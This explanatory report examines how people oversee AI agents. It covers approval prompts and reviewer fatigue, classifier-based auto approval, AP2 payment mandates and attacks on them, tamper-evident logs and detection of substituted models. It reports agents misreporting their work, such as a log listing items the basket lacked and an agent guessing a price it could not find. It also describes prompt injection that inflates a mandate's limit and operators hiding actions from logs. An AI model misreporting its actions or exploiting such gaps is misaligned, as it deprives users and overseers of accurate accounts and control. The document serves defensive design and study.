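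In the largest experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in which one permission prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the same rates applied to the $40,000 transfer, asking for approval would prevent $136 of expected loss early in a session and $40 after 50 other prompts. But the testers had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result to support a product that replaces these prompts.

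People do somewhat better when they have time to examine finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with basic Python skills each complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks did not reveal. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the error in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking users whether they were sure would not have identified most of the failures.

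In that experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners fixed 17%, though these groups had only seven and six members. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants caught about the same share of hidden errors before seeing the agent visibly fail (39%) as afterwards (40%). However, they fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Though small, these numbers suggest that any extra attention may not last long.

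Shopping and looking things up are closer to what most users would delegate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each with a web-browsing agent. In the first, participants asked how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer. In another task, a participant ordering a pizza through the agent added garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items, but the basket held two.

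In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when it listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can visit the right sites in a sensible order and still copy down the wrong price.

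People catch an error more easily when it changes the visible result. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 70% of people overseeing a web agent noticed and corrected an extra item in the shopping basket. But supervising also narrowed their attention to the agent's chosen path, and they became less aware of manipulative designs elsewhere on the page. All the participants in the aquarium study worked for a large technology company, and everyone in these experiments knew they were being studied. Ordinary users at home may well check less.

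Usage data point the same way but are harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most commands are harmless, so nearly all of those approvals might be correct. The 25% of interactive sessions that start with the prompts switched off are stronger evidence. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers may have become less careful, or the code may have improved.

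*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt did not show what the action would do. Because every report describes damage, they cannot show how often switching off approval prompts leads to harm.

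### Better questions and other reviewers

A good approval prompt describes what the action will do. In an example from the file-damage study, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. For a flight, Shi and DiFranzo propose that the agent show the exact itinerary, final price, travellers and restrictions just before it pays, because "shall I proceed?" gives the user nothing to check. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can undo the action.

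Clearer displays have not yet solved the problem. In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface built around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

A program can do some of the checking. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky, now reviews each step and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands that the company had shown to its testers. The testers refused only six of the commands it let through, so adding their decisions would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

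Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and one of the company's models graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. In October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, although all the published test data concern programming. A classifier that recognises dangerous commands may miss everyday mistakes, such as ordering a shirt in the wrong size or using the wrong address for someone's brother.

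Where a person still reviews an agent's output, someone should test whether the review works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in the output and counting how many the reviewer catches. It also proposes that nobody who benefits from the output being approved should review it. An employer could run the error test on staff who approve an agent's payments, but a person using an agent to shop at home would need the operator to run it.

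### What developers disclose about approval and remedies

Before choosing an agent, a user might want to know where it stops for approval and what happens if it gets something wrong. Shi and DiFranzo examined how much of this an outsider can learn from public documents. They collected 63 documents published since 2020, of which 46 were research papers and 17 were other sources such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Their framework follows an action through seven stages, from the permission behind it to the chance to contest it, and they recorded how clearly each document described the functions in those stages.

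| Stage | What the researchers looked for | Clearly visible | Partly visible | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Limits on the agent's authority | 17 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| Action | The tools through which it acts | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Trace | A record of what it did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Checkpoint | A pause before an action with consequences | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Validation | A check independent of the agent | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
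| Recovery | A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Contestation | A way to challenge the action and get a remedy | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

The rows for checkpoints, validation and recovery add up to 62 because the researchers judged that each did not apply to one artefact.

The low counts partly reflect strict definitions. A general promise of human oversight counted as only partly visible unless the artefact showed when the system would pause and for which actions. Running the same model again did not automatically count as independent validation, and retrying a failed task did not count as recovery, since sending a second email does not retract the first. The many "partly visible" entries show that developers often mention review or rollback but seldom give enough detail for anyone to rely on it. The only clear example of contestability came from a general framework for designing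 AI that people can challenge, not from a description of a working agent.

Thirty artefacts clearly acknowledged effects on people other than the user, but they rarely provided for notifying those people or letting them object. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of an airline agent that keeps a complete log and follows company policy. Another traveller on the booking could still bear the cost of a change, with no way to challenge it.

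Shi and DiFranzo conclude that when people stop watching each step, verification moves into the software and procedures around the agent. If those only keep records, users have to find and prove errors when it is too late to prevent them. The counts give limited support to this argument. Shi and DiFranzo chose artefacts that described their systems in detail, so the sample is not representative, and one person did the main coding without an independent check. Most of the sample is research papers, and researchers presenting a new agent have little reason to describe a complaints procedure. The 17 other sources showed the same pattern, with tools clearly visible in 11 and approval points in 1, but that is a small group.

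The study also covered only public information. A company may have careful approval points that it has never described, or it may describe them well but have built them badly. Someone would have to test the product itself to find out.

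## Recording what the user authorised

In the shirt case, the user's instruction never reached the retailer. A mandate, the signed record of what she allowed, would carry her limits to the retailer and the payment company. Google announced one detailed design for mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. Work on the standard will continue in the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards.

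AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that today's payment systems are designed for a person who clicks "buy" on a website she trusts, so they have no secure way to check an agent's authority.

### Who takes part and what each one checks

AP2 divides a purchase among five roles.

| Role | What it does | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, fills the cart and pays | Nothing that the other roles rely on |
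| Trusted surface | Shows the user the terms on an approval screen | That the user has identified herself and agrees |
| Merchant | Signs the cart and supplies the goods | That the user allowed these items from this shop |
| Credential provider | Supplies the means of payment, as a digital wallet does | That the payment is within the user's limits |
| Merchant payment processor | Processes the payment for the merchant | That the payment belongs to this cart |

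AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads, such as a product description, changes what the agent does. It therefore treats every language model as a potential attacker. It bars the trusted surface from using a language model and requires every check to run in ordinary code that gives the same answer each time.

One company may take several or all of the five roles. A company that supplied the agent, the approval screen and the wallet would be checking its own work, and only the merchant's side would be independent of it.

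### Two mandates for one signed cart

The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how much it may pay, to whom and by what means, and goes to the companies that handle the money. This split protects privacy, because the wallet provider does not need to know which shirt she chose and the merchant does not need to know her budget.

Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has not yet found. A closed mandate authorises one particular cart or payment.

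The merchant signs the final cart, and software computes a hash of the signed cart. Both closed mandates contain this hash, which ties them to the same purchase. If someone attached the payment mandate for a $28 shirt to a different $28 cart, the hashes would not match and the check would fail. In a dispute, an investigator can use the shared hash to match the two mandates.

AP2 also requires the merchant to use a type of signature that contains random data, so that someone who guessed the cart's contents could not reproduce its hash.

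### Buying with the user present

When the user is there to approve the final cart, the purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs it.
2. The agent asks the credential provider which payment methods are available and picks one.
3. The agent drafts the two closed mandates, and the trusted surface displays them.
4. The user confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
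5. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent passes the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the cart and starts the payment.
7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart.
8. The processor and the merchant each return a signed receipt.

AP2 notes that an ordinary checkout page can often replace this procedure, since the user sees the final cart either way. Mandates are more useful when the user is absent.

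### Buying while the user is away

The agent first shows the user its interpretation of the purchase request. If she agrees with it, she approves an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate, then leaves. Both mandates contain the agent's public key, so only someone with the agent's private key can use them.

Later, the agent finds a suitable product and the merchant signs the cart. The agent signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The merchant and the credential provider each check that the closed mandate stays within the limits the user approved. The agent should reveal only the limits that matter for this purchase, so a shop need not learn which other shops she would have accepted.

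If a merchant or credential provider cannot tell whether the purchase meets a limit, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final cart. This approval step does not depend on the agent's judgement. Software that does not recognise a limit must treat it as not met.

AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and the sample mandates in its documentation last one hour. The documentation also advises that agents let users manage their active mandates. The current version does not cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another, so it does not yet specify how a user's limits would bind a second agent that her own agent delegates to.

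### A shirt for up to $30

Suppose the user wants the agent to buy a shirt for up to $30 while she is at work. The open checkout mandate names one shop, lists two shirts by product number and sets the quantity at one. The open payment mandate names the same shop as payee and sets a maximum of 3,000, because AP2 counts this limit in cents. The standard limit on items takes a list of specific products, so the agent has to find candidate shirts before she signs.

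If the agent returns with a $28 cart containing one of the shirts, both sides accept it. If $6 of postage brings the total to $34, the merchant's check still passes, because the shirt and the shop are on the list and the checkout mandate contains no price limit. The credential provider compares the total of 3,400 cents with the limit of 3,000 and refuses to issue a payment token. If it skipped that comparison, the payment processor might still catch the problem, but the merchant could not detect it from the checkout mandate.

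| Cart | Merchant's check | Credential provider's check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One listed shirt, $28 in total | Pass | Pass | The purchase goes through |
| One listed shirt, $34 with postage | Pass | Fail | No payment token |
| Two listed shirts on sale, $29 in total | Fail | Pass | The merchant refuses the order |
| One listed shirt, $28 in total, after she said "do not buy" | Pass | Pass | The purchase goes through |

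The last row is Luitel's case. None of AP2's standard limits means "do not buy". AP2 doesn't need one if the agent understands her, because the agent then requests no mandate and a shop that insists on one refuses the order. But if the agent drafts open mandates for a purchase of up to $30, and she approves them thinking that she is setting a price range for the search, every later check succeeds.

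The record would also count against her. AP2's mandates have no field for the user's own words, so they would show that she approved a $30 purchase but not what she had instructed. Luitel's proposed record would include the rule not to buy. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limit, so they could add one that permits only a search. Shops that didn't recognise it would have to refuse the purchase, because AP2 treats an unfamiliar limit as failed.

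None of this helps at a shop that does not ask for mandates. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a common format for online shopping that works with AP2, applies mandates only when both the business and the agent's platform declare support for them. Where mandates do not apply, an agent with an old access token could still order the shirt.

### What a valid signature does not prove

A user can sign a mandate without reading it carefully. Most of Anthropic's testers let a clearly dangerous command through, and a limit of $80 when the user expected $50 is easier to miss.

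AP2 allows either the user or the agent's operator to sign to confirm her approval. The user can sign with her own key if she has a digital credential from an issuer that the shop trusts. Alternatively, the operator can sign with its own key after obtaining her consent through its approval screen. This second arrangement is easier to set up, but the signature then proves only that the operator vouches for her approval. If she denies having approved the purchase, the shop has only the operator's word that she did. The sample open mandates in AP2's documentation carry an operator's key.

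A signature also doesn't show that the agent chose well. If a merchant's misleading description leads the agent to buy a poor shirt for $29, the purchase is still within the user's limits. AP2 is meant to cap the damage in such cases, and a $30 limit does that.

The mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute if someone keeps them. AP2 does not specify how long companies must store them or how a user or her bank can obtain them. It also leaves the card networks and the law to determine who pays.

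### Problems that arise before signing

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined AP2 version 0.2 for ways a purchase could go wrong even if the cryptography works. They considered who might interfere, through which component and for what purpose. No complete public AP2 deployment was available, so they built their own test system with five arrangements of agents and tools. They identified 48 threats in five groups.

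| What goes wrong | Threats | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The mandate differs from what the user meant | 10 | The approval screen's summary does not match the signed terms |
| A check credits a signature to the wrong party | 9 | A key for one role passes as a key for another |
| A company relies on software or services it should not trust | 13 | The agent runs on a different language model from the one its operator intended |
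| A mandate loses its link to the transaction | 9 | Someone uses the same mandate again |
| The records do not show who was responsible | 7 | A marketplace's name hides the actual seller |

Eight threats were rated "High" in at least one arrangement. The rating averages a standard severity score with a score for agent features, such as autonomy and memory, then multiplies the result by 0.97 because the attacks are demonstrations rather than real incidents. For manipulation of the agent before signing, this gives (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97, or 7.2, just above the "High" threshold of 7.0. The scores assume that a company has no defences. They rank the threats but do not estimate how often an attack on a working system would succeed.

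Five demonstrations covered all eight. In one, a user wants a camera for no more than $50, but the mandate she signs allows up to $80 and lets the agent pay anyone. All the signatures are valid. The error occurs when her request is turned into limits, because the seller's claims about extra costs influence the draft and a language model that should have rejected those claims accepts them.

Aviv and colleagues would repair this by taking the decision away from the language model. Fixed code would compare the draft with the user's limit, and the seller's text could be used as a source for the price but not as a reason to raise the limit. The approval screen would show the exact maximum and warn her if the mandate did not restrict who receives the money. For this to work, the system has to store her $50 limit as a number before the agent reads anything from the seller, so it would not help much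 with a request that gives no amount, such as "something reasonable for my nephew".

In another demonstration, companies share software tools. AP2 verifies signed documents but not which company is calling a tool, so a rival merchant's request can pass for one from a party with more authority. The fix is to sign each request with the caller's identity, role and transaction, and to tie each tool to one approved server.

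Aviv and colleagues also describe earlier work by Debi and colleagues on version 0.1, in which malicious content manipulated a shopping agent's product rankings and led it to leak user data, despite the signed mandates. A mandate covers the purchase and cannot prevent the agent from revealing information it holds while it shops.

### Using a mandate twice or for the wrong purchase

Agents often repeat a request when they get no answer. If the reply to an order for a $28 shirt goes missing, the agent may order again, and the user receives two shirts for $56. Each order is within her $30 limit and carries a valid signature.

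Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, studied this problem and a related one, in which a mandate meant for one task or merchant reaches another. The eBay team analysed AP2 before version 0.2 and proposed a checking service between the agent and the merchant. Each mandate contains a number that the service accepts only once, even if several copies arrive at once. It also contains a hash of the task, the agent, the merchant and the permitted action, which the service recomputes from the actual request.

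In simulations, the service stopped every attack, with no false alarms and a delay of about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions per second. A comparison system stopped none, but the researchers had built it without either check, so its failure is little evidence of how AP2 performs in practice. More usefully, they also tested the two checks separately and found that each stops attacks the other misses. The delay seems short, though it could be longer in real payment systems, where many computers would have to agree on which numbers had already been used.

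Version 0.2 addresses much of this. Closed mandates contain the hash of the cart, and an agent must not present another mandate for the same task until it has a signed rejection of the last one. Payment companies "may" reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. The agent's side is mainly responsible for preventing overlaps, although AP2 treats agents as potential attackers. A single-use check by the credential provider would protect the user even when the agent's own safeguards fail.

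### Looking for gaps with formal proofs

Tests can reveal only the problems that someone thinks to test for. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) modelled AP2 and three other payment protocols in Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for sequences of events that break a stated rule. The attacker in the model can intercept, change and repeat messages but cannot break the cryptography, and the agent may depart from the user's wishes.

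Many of the rules require that if an effect occurs at time *i*, a matching condition was met at some time *j* < *i*. In the shirt example, every charge must follow an authorisation for that cart. If Tamarin finds a charge without one, the researchers check whether the protocol's documents permit that sequence or whether their model is wrong. They then add the smallest missing requirement and run the proof again.

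The researchers examined 86 cases across the four protocols. Forty-six reproduced known problems or helped calibrate the method, and 40 were new findings. They confirmed ten representative findings outside the model, through working demonstrations or checks against the protocols' software and data formats. The 40 findings are inconsistencies in the designs, and not all of them would necessarily lead to theft. A company may also have added a check that the specification omits. Still, the results show that each step of a payment can be valid while the whole transaction departs from what the user authorised.

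### When the wallet signs less than the mandate says

On a card network, the company that issued a payment token can check the merchant, the amount and the expiry date before the payment goes through. An agent can also pay with a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. The stablecoin's contract, a program on a public blockchain, then does the checking, and it reads only the fields that the user's wallet signed. The mandate may also name the order and the company that should submit the payment, but the contract has no access to the mandate.

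You, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Unbound*, call the difference the authority gap:

authority gap = payments that the signature makes possible − payments that the mandate allows

Suppose a mandate allows a single payment of ten tokens, and the wallet signs an allowance of ten. The recipient could then withdraw five tokens twice. The total would be correct, but the user authorised only one payment.

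The researchers compared 12 ways of authorising a payment against nine kinds of violation, such as paying the wrong person or paying late. They ran 31,800 trials on local copies of deployed contract code, and every result matched their predictions. They ran each combination 300 times and its result never changed, so the trials amount to 106 separate checks. The same team made the predictions, wrote the attacks and judged the outcomes.

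They looked closely at x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay for web services. Its usual method fixes the payee, the amount and the deadline, but the mandate doesn't specify who may submit the payment or which order it is for. Anyone who obtains the signature can therefore submit the payment, and a merchant that checks only the payee and the amount could count it towards a different order at the same price.

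In a sample of 26,653 stablecoin payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain network, 98.7% used a method that let anyone holding the signature submit the payment. That person could submit it early and disrupt the sale, or hold it back until the deadline, but could not redirect the money. The study measured this exposure and did not observe anyone exploiting it. The median payment was about half a cent.

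The problem with orders has a simple fix. Each payment already contains a one-time number, which wallets normally choose at random. If the wallet uses a hash of the mandate's terms instead, the merchant can recompute the hash and reject a payment meant for another order. In the trials, this change cut successful substitutions from 300 out of 300 to none.

Controlling who submits the payment is harder. If a separate company submits it for an ordinary merchant account, the money has to pass through another contract that checks the terms and forwards the payment. The researchers built such a contract, and it rejected all 10,800 altered mandates they tried. It added about $0.00018 per payment compared with a transfer that only the recipient can submit, which raises the cost of settling a median payment from 13% to 16% of the amount.

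The extra contract also makes the payment harder for the user to check. When the researchers tried it with MetaMask, a popular wallet, the approval screen showed the contract's address instead of the merchant's. When they changed the order, only the one-time number on the screen changed, and a user could not tell from it what she was buying. You et al. suggest that wallets should read the mandate and display the merchant, the amount and the order, but the user would then rely on the wallet to do this correctly.

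### What other payment schemes record

The other protocols in the formal analysis by Jiang and colleagues leave different evidence. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, works with merchants' existing payment systems. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), like x402, builds payment into requests for web services.

| Scheme | What it records | Who can check it |
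|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user's limits, the signed cart, the payment and receipts | The merchant checks the cart; the credential provider and the payment processor check the payment |
| ACP | The merchant's checkout, and a payment token limited by amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry | The merchant checks the checkout; the token's issuer checks the payment |
| MPP | The service's request for payment, the credential sent in reply and a receipt | The service that requested payment |
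| x402 | The service's terms and a signed payment | The service or a company acting for it, and the token's contract for stablecoin payments |

An ACP token with a $30 limit could stop the $34 cart, as AP2 does. But the token's limits do not cover which shirts the user would accept, so the token would be weaker evidence if the agent bought the wrong one. MPP and x402 suit small, immediate purchases such as a single data request, where the user may not care which item the agent picks but does care about the total after 10,000 requests.

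Detailed records of the user's wishes also appear less common than simple payment signatures. Jiang and colleagues cite x402's own figure of more than 75 million transactions in a recent 30-day period, while Aviv and colleagues had no complete public AP2 deployment to test. AP2 requires more of everyone involved, because merchants, wallets and payment processors must all adopt it before its checks work from end to end.

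### Mandates for changing records

AP2's method of authorisation does not depend on the action being a payment. A user approves a statement of what the agent may do, the agent presents it to a service, and the service checks the requested action against it and returns a signed receipt. AP2's designers say the method could apply more generally, and allow others to define new types of mandate.

A benefits agency could use a mandate for the woman who wanted to change her address. It would let the agent change only the address field. If the agent submitted a form that also changed the number of adults from one to two, the agency's software would reject it. An ordinary access token might let the agent edit the whole file. The agency would have to define limits that match its forms, check them in its own system, and describe them on an approval screen in words claimants understand.

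The mandate would be useful even if she had given the agent wider permission, for instance to update her household details. The agency would then accept the answer adding an extra adult, but its record would show that she had signed the general permission and the agent had signed the answer. At present the agency records that answer as her own statement. A caseworker who could see who had signed what would have a reason to ask her whether the answer was true. Her brother would still need separate protection, since her signature cannot show that he agreed to anything.

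## Proving what the system did

A mandate can establish what a user allowed, but not what the agent did with her permission. Suppose the woman with the benefits file tells the agency that her agent, not she, added a second adult to her household. The operator's records might confirm this, but the operator has an interest in the outcome, and nobody else can tell whether it kept those records honestly. To settle the matter without taking its word, an outsider would need evidence for four claims:

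1. The model that ran is the one the operator says it uses.
2. The model received this input: her instruction and her brother's email.
3. It produced this action: a form listing two adults.
4. Nobody has changed the record of these events since.

Statistical tests can suggest that an operator has swapped its model, if the tester has a reliable copy of the right one for comparison. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software is running on it, is stronger evidence of which model is in use but depends on trusting the hardware's manufacturer. If the user and the operator both sign the input, neither can easily deny it later. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a particular model produced the output from the input, and the checker has to trust only the mathematics and the published identity of the model. The agency's own copy of the form is good evidence of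 the action because the operator does not control it. A tamper-evident log exposes later changes to the record, but only if someone other than the operator holds a copy of its latest hash.

Courts already use such records. *VCT* (Xing, Li et al., 2026) cites an affidavit in a criminal case, *United States v. Rinderknecht*, that relied on the defendant's questions to ChatGPT as evidence of intent. Plaintiffs suing Character Technologies and OpenAI have also submitted complete conversations. Authenticating these records depends on seized devices, later admissions or the assumption that nobody altered the company's logs. Screenshots are easy to forge, and a shared chat link often leads to a page that the company can change.

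### How a log exposes later changes

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The benefits agent's log might have entries for receiving the instruction, reading the email and changing the household field. If the operator later deletes the entry about the email, the hash in the next entry will no longer match the entry before it. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta, who used it to time-stamp documents.

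An operator that controls the whole log can still alter an entry undetected by recomputing every later hash, which makes the chain consistent again. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, therefore lets operators deposit the latest hash in outside storage that they cannot overwrite. A rewritten chain would end in a different hash from the deposited one.

Checking a chain means working through its entries in order, which is slow when there are a million. A Merkle tree is faster to check. Software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies how Certificate Transparency uses such trees. That system publicly logs the certificates browsers use to recognise websites, so that a site's owner can notice one issued to an impostor.

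In a log of eight entries, someone who has the root can check that it includes entry 3 with only three more hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. She hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of these in turn, and compares the final hash with the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof:

number of hashes = log₂(number of entries)

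log₂(1,048,576) = 20

20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

A log of about a million entries therefore needs a proof no longer than a short paragraph of text. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. For a log of this size, this second proof needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

Such records take little storage or computing time. The prototype that Xing and colleagues built for chat records added 0.9% to the storage needed for 21 kilobytes of text, and its main operations took from less than a millisecond to a few milliseconds. The user's device and the server both sign the root of her account, so the server cannot later substitute another instruction for hers unless it also obtains her signature.

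### When an operator keeps two logs

A dishonest operator could show the woman a log in which the agent took the number of adults from an email, and show the agency another in which she typed it herself. Each log would have its own root, and every proof drawn from it would be valid. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log's operator can defeat their checks by showing different versions to different people, and say that users therefore have to treat the log as a trusted third party.

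To detect this, people outside the operator have to compare roots. They can appoint witnesses, independent organisations that sign each root they receive, and reject any root without enough signatures. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), which applies the idea to hardware tests, notes that this works unless the witnesses collude. *Fortress* (2026) describes two other arrangements, in which either the operator posts its roots on a bulletin board that everyone trusts or the log's users pass on the roots they receive. *Fortress* explores whether existing contacts, such as those in a messaging app, could compare roots instead.

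In the chat system by Xing and colleagues, a user's phone and laptop exchange roots signed by the server. If the server has given the two devices incompatible versions of her account, its signatures are evidence against it. But this check covers only her own devices, so the agency would still need to check that the root it received carries her signature.

These checks expose the deception only when someone compares the two versions, and none of them prevents it. A failed check also has to identify correctly who is at fault. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) describes a case in which an attacker on the network replays an old message from an honest log. The old message lacks a newer entry, so the honest log appears to have hidden that entry unless the check takes account of when the log issued the message.

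### Events that never reached the log

An operator can hide an action by not recording it. The chain is still intact, the witnesses still sign the root, and nothing in the log shows that an entry is missing. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. It protects the events it receives but cannot ensure that it receives all of them.

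An agent's log can be checked against a second record that the agent does not write. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the invented example of a firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The claim is too vague to test, so Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments sent in March under one version of the firm's policy. The auditor then compares three records: the agent's log, the approvals held by a separate authorisation server, and the deliveries recorded by the mail gateway, through which every external email must pass.

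For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window. The gateway delivered the email, but the authorisation server has no approval for it. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim that every email delivered in March was approved. To prove the claim, the auditor would have to match every delivery that month with an approval. For another email, the server's log for that hour has been lost, so the auditor cannot reach a verdict.

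A shopper can check the agent's log against her card statement. A charge missing from the log reveals an omission, and a logged purchase with no charge also needs explaining. She has no similar record of which emails the agent read or which cheaper shirts it passed over, because those steps leave no trace outside the operator's systems.

### Testing for a substituted model

A log can list one model when a different one produced the output. An operator that rents its model may itself be deceived, because the supplier can save money by answering with a smaller model or a quantised copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely and costs less to run.

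*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a customer could detect from outside that a provider had substituted a different model. Asking the model what it was worked poorly, because models generally gave only their family name and developer, and a hidden instruction often got them to claim another identity. Earlier work had reported that trained classifiers could tell unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller models from one family with about 80%. Between a model and its quantised copy, accuracy fell to between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance.

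A more formal test compares two sets of answers to the same questions, one from the supplier and one from a trusted copy of the model. It measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token, a word or part of a word:

difference = average similarity within the supplier's set + average similarity within the trusted set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

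If the same model produced both sets of answers, the difference between them should be close to zero. To allow for chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the sets many times and checks how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the original one. Cai and colleagues set the threshold so that an honest supplier would fail 5% of the time. With the larger models, the test flagged a cheating supplier only about 5% of the time, no more often than an honest one, when 20% of the answers came from a quantised model. With smaller models, it caught fewer than 20% of cases even when every answer came from the quantised model.

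Standard benchmarks were no more reliable. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and its quantised copy scored 77.8%. On a set of hard science questions, the copy scored higher than the original, at 33.2% against 29.6%. A supplier could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

Honest suppliers can also fail the tests. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services and to their own copies of the same models, with random word choice turned off. The answers never matched exactly, probably because the hardware and software differed.

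The strongest evidence came from log probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each token. They change noticeably even when a supplier quantises a model. But the tester needs a copy of the right model for comparison, which rules out most commercial models, and the supplier has to provide the log probabilities. In March 2025, four of the 11 suppliers that Cai and colleagues surveyed provided none.

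*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) applies newer tests to relays, which resell access to other companies' models. It builds a fingerprint of each model from a reference service's answers, so the tester needs no copy of the model. The 16 models in its main benchmark include Claude and GPT models. The method detects full substitution, and also tries to identify the substitute and estimate the share of requests a relay diverts to it. A fingerprint taken from the developer's own service could expose a dishonest reseller, but if the developer had already swapped the model there, the fingerprint would describe the wrong model.

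Someone using a shopping agent can't run any of these tests, because she sees the agent's messages and purchases but has no direct access to the model. The operator or an outside tester would have to run them for her.

### Attestation by hardware

Hardware can provide firmer evidence if the operator agrees to use it. As a server starts, a protected chip computes a hash of the software being loaded and signs it with a key that the operator cannot extract. Anyone who knows the correct hash can then check whether the server is running the expected software.

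Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service that works this way. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac:

1. Apple publishes the hash of each software release in a public tamper-evident log.
2. Each server produces an attestation of the software it is running.
3. The user's device compares the attestation with the log, and encrypts her request so that only servers running a listed release can read it.
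4. The server answers the request and deletes her data.

The device does all the checking before it sends anything, so she is protected even if she has never heard of attestation. Researchers can also inspect the software, though Apple gives itself up to 90 days after listing a release to publish it. Until then, outsiders know the hash of the running software but may not know what it does.

*PCC* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, objects that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits what the system can guarantee. Users have to trust Apple not to certify a server that isn't running the listed software. Apple has an outside observer monitor its hardware checks, and Apple (2026) published Ernst & Young's examination of its controls over preparing the servers, which covers May 2025 to April 2026. These measures make cheating harder, but users still depend on Apple and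 the firms it hires.

Apple has since reduced this dependence for part of the service. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in June 2026 that some requests would run in Google's data centres on Nvidia and Intel hardware. For components that could leak user data, the attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so one dishonest or compromised manufacturer should not be able to fake it alone. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident list of all the Google hardware used for these requests. It still decides which software its devices accept. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

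Google's own private AI service launched with less for outsiders to check. Google relied on an external auditor's review of the design and promised further attestation later. The review, by NCC Group (2025), covered selected components, including the service's transparency log. Such a review can find design mistakes, but unlike attestation, it does not check the server that handles a particular request.

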